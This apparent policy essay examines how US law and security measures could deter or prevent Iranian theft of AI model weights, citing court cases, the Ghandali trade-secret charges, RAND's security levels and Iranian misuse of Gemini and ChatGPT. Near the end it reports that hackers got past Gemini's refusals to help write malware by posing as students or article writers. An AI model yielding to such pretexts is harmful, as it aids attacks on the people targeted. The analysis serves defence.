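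In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by an American who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. The court found that part of the wrong had happened outside the United States, because Ethiopia had allegedly planned and launched the attack from abroad. Two years later, a judge in New York dismissed the Democratic Party's claim against Russia over the hacking of its computers before the 2016 election.

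Iran loses its immunity in some terrorism cases because the United States lists it as a state sponsor of terrorism. This exception to immunity covers deaths and injuries from acts such as killings and hostage-taking, so it would not help a company that had lost data. Families who have won large judgments against Iran have had great difficulty collecting the money.

Contractors that hack for governments have less protection from lawsuits than the governments themselves. In 2021 an appeals court let WhatsApp sue NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, although NSO said it had acted for foreign states. A jury later awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO fought the case, but an Iranian contractor would probably not appear in court, and the victim would win a judgment against a company with nothing in the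 United States to seize.

### Would any of this protect model weights?

No public case shows Iran stealing the weights of an AI model. Ding took information about chips and software, and the engineers accused of taking Google's secrets to Iran allegedly took designs for phone processors. This is limited reassurance, because a company may not notice that somebody has copied its weights, and may not have to tell the public if it does notice. For example, California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to report a theft of weights as a safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

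Weights are an attractive target because they store the result of very expensive work in a few files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies two terabytes, about a sixteenth of what the Mabna Institute's hackers allegedly took from universities. Anyone with enough suitable chips could run a stolen copy without paying to train it, and could retrain it to remove its safeguards.

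Legal measures would affect an officer in Tehran, an employee inside the United States and a foreign company very differently.

| Thief | Arrest | Sanctions | Lawsuit | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in Tehran | Only if he travels | Add little to existing restrictions | Unlikely to produce any money | Satellite companies: 0 of 3 arrested |
| Employee in the United States | Likely once investigators have evidence | Rarely needed | Possible, but he could not repay the value of a model | Google secrets and Iran: 3 of 3 arrested |
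| Foreign company | Possible for executives who travel | Can cost it investors and suppliers | Effective if it has American assets | Ding's start-up and its investor: sanctioned |

### An officer in Tehran

The 2020 satellite case is a good guide to what would happen if the IRGC stole an AI model. The alleged victims included a satellite-tracking company and a satellite communications company. The U.S. Department of Justice did not charge economic espionage, even though the alleged customer was part of a foreign state. This made little practical difference, because the fraud charge carried a longer maximum sentence than economic espionage and none of the three accused men is known to have been arrested.

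Sanctions under the 2022 act would add little, because other American sanctions already freeze an IRGC officer's property and keep him out of the United States. The government that gave him the order would have even less to fear. Suppose a stolen model were worth $500 million to Iran and the chance of punishment were 2 per cent. Even if the punishment came immediately, it would have to cost Iran more than $25 billion for the theft to lose Iran money on average.

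Iranian hackers already target technology firms. The Treasury said in August 2026 that the group working for the MOIS had stolen data from American information technology companies, among others. It did not say that any of them developed AI.

### An employee in the United States

On 19 February 2026 the authorities arrested three engineers in San Jose, California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* named them as Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. Both sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi had worked at another company that designs mobile processors. All three are presumed innocent, and there is no public record of a plea or verdict.

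Prosecutors say that Samaneh Ghandali sent more than 300 Google files to a foreign messaging service between August 2021 and July 2023, and that her sister sent more than 35. The files dealt mainly with the security of the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones, though some training documents described the processor's machine-learning accelerator. Google's monitoring of file transfers out of its network detected Samaneh Ghandali's uploads in July 2023. The company questioned her, cut off her access and dismissed her. She signed a statement that she had not shared the files with anyone.

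According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, she then began photographing her husband's work screen, which leaves no record of a file transfer. She took about 24 photographs on the evening of 6 December 2023, and the couple left for Iran the next day. While they were there, somebody used her laptop to open at least 19 photographs of his employer's documents, and he allegedly opened or downloaded more of the company's secrets.

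In March 2024 the FBI searched the family's home and found a laptop with more than 800 photographs of screens. Two months later another chip company hired Samaneh Ghandali as a security research engineer. The company may not have known about the search, because investigators rarely tell employers about people they have not charged. The charges came almost two years after the search.

Prosecutors charged trade-secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction, but not economic espionage. They did not allege that anyone in Iran's government had requested or received the files. After the ruling in Ding's case, leaving out economic espionage looks sensible, because opening a file in Iran is much easier to prove than an intention to help the Iranian state. Obstruction carries the longest maximum sentence of the charges, at 20 years.

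The case shows that American law can reach an insider in a way it cannot reach a hacker in Iran. All three suspects were at home when prosecutors were ready to act, whereas only one of 44 alleged Iranian state hackers is known to have been arrested. An engineer in California also has a well-paid career, a home and perhaps immigration status to lose. The threat of prosecution should therefore deter many insiders, though perhaps not those whose relatives in Iran are in danger.

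The law did not protect the secrets in time. If the allegations are true, Google took almost two years to notice the main series of uploads, and the charges came 31 months after that. By then the information had spread to personal devices and to the computers of two other companies.

Model weights would be harder to steal by photographing a screen. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters, at one byte per character, a thief would need 400 million photographs to copy a two-terabyte model. He would have to transfer the files themselves, and the company's monitoring systems could detect a transfer that large. He could still photograph a few pages explaining how the company trains its models, which might be worth a great deal to a rival.

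### A foreign company

Criminal cases against foreign companies can move slowly. American prosecutors charged Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and its subsidiaries with economic espionage over DuPont's method for making a white pigment. A businessman in California went to prison for his part in selling the method. The companies never stood trial. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its case against them after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

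Economic penalties are more promising, because a company that steals a model presumably wants to make money from it. It may need American chips, foreign investors or customers who won't buy stolen goods. IIPLA's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions* reports that Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and export restrictions over "industrial-scale distillation attacks". Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, but the same penalties could apply to a company that used stolen weights.

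The victim would first have to show that the rival's product came from its own model. If a company offered a stolen model under a new name, identical errors or unusual phrases might reveal the theft. If it used the model only internally, perhaps to write software, the victim might never suspect it. In either case, legal action would threaten an Iranian company less than a Chinese one, because Iranian companies have almost no lawful American business to lose.

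### Why late punishment does little

When police seize a laptop containing stolen model weights, the thief may still have copies on servers in several countries, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A court can order a defendant to delete any copies, and a company can ask the defendant to swear that they have done so. Google allegedly obtained such sworn statements from both Ghandali sisters, and prosecutors say both were false.

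Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so the company's model can keep answering customers' questions with no visible sign of a theft. Prosecutors said in their first indictment of Ding that Google found his main series of uploads about eight months after they ended, and only after learning that he had presented himself to investors at a Beijing conference as the head of a start-up. A state using a stolen model in secret would not make such a public presentation.

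Stolen weights are probably most valuable in the first months, before better models replace them. If a thief expects to get most of the benefit within a year, charges filed after 31 months come too late to prevent that. They can only punish him, and he may have moved abroad by then. Late charges may still deter other employees. They also help the company's customers and investors understand what happened, but they cannot restore the company's control over that version of the model.

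### Making the theft fail

Deterrence by denial avoids these problems because it does not depend on identifying or catching anyone. The best-known plan for it is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND. Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and set out five levels of security. The third should stop most criminal groups and insiders, the fourth should stop ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level.

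Iran's hackers have relied heavily on phishing, default passwords and exposed equipment, so the fourth level would probably stop most of what they are publicly known to do. RAND's advice begins with simple steps, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people access them. RAND also recommends programmes to detect insider threats, and hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while a model is running, so that a thief who copies them without the key can't use them.

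Limiting how fast data can leave a system is especially useful for protecting model weights, because the files are so large. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same copy would take almost 19 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing it.

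AI companies' safety frameworks rely on this kind of protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that they would stop the most sophisticated state hackers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, recommends security levels based on RAND's, with higher levels for more dangerous models.

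Legal measures and security can support each other. The logs that help a company stop an insider can also be used as evidence against him, and strong security makes it easier to prove in court that the company's model weights were a trade secret. But an officer in Tehran who steals them will most likely never be punished, so the company has to choose its defences on the assumption that the thief will go unpunished.

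### Iranian hackers as users of AI

Iranian hackers are publicly known to have used American AI models as customers. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) reported that Iranian state-backed hackers used its Gemini chatbot more than any other country's did. More than ten Iranian groups had used it to research defence organisations, look for software weaknesses and write material for their campaigns. APT42, which Google had linked to attacks on the 2024 presidential campaigns, accounted for over 30 per cent of the Iranian use. Google found that Gemini had made the hackers more productive but had not given them new kinds of attack.

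By November 2025 Google was describing more ambitious uses of Gemini. MuddyWater, the group tied to the MOIS, had asked it for help writing malware. When safeguards blocked the requests, the hackers said they were students working on a university project or were writing an article on cybersecurity. APT42 had tried to build a tool that would turn plain-language questions into searches of personal data, such as a search for the owner of a phone number. In February 2026 Google added that APT42 had used Gemini to find official email addresses and invent believable reasons for contacting its targets.

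AI companies usually respond by closing the accounts. In October 2024, OpenAI closed the accounts of users connected with CyberAv3ngers, the persona of Shahid Kaveh. The users had asked ChatGPT about default passwords for industrial equipment, and OpenAI thought the answers had given them little they could not have found elsewhere. American and French officials have since blamed the group for further attacks on industrial equipment, so losing the accounts evidently did not stop it.

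A banned hacker loses his account and perhaps a few days' work. He can register again with a new email address and a foreign internet connection, which he probably needed anyway because the main American chatbots are not officially available in Iran. He can also switch to a model whose weights are free to download, so that no company can see his questions or close his account.

A company can achieve more by watching the accounts before closing them. One of the MuddyWater hackers pasted into Gemini a script containing the address of the group's control server and the encryption key for its messages. Google said this mistake had helped it disrupt the wider campaign. A company can learn such details this way only while the hackers are using its servers. If they stole the model's weights and ran it on their own machines, the company couldn't watch what they did or cut off their access.
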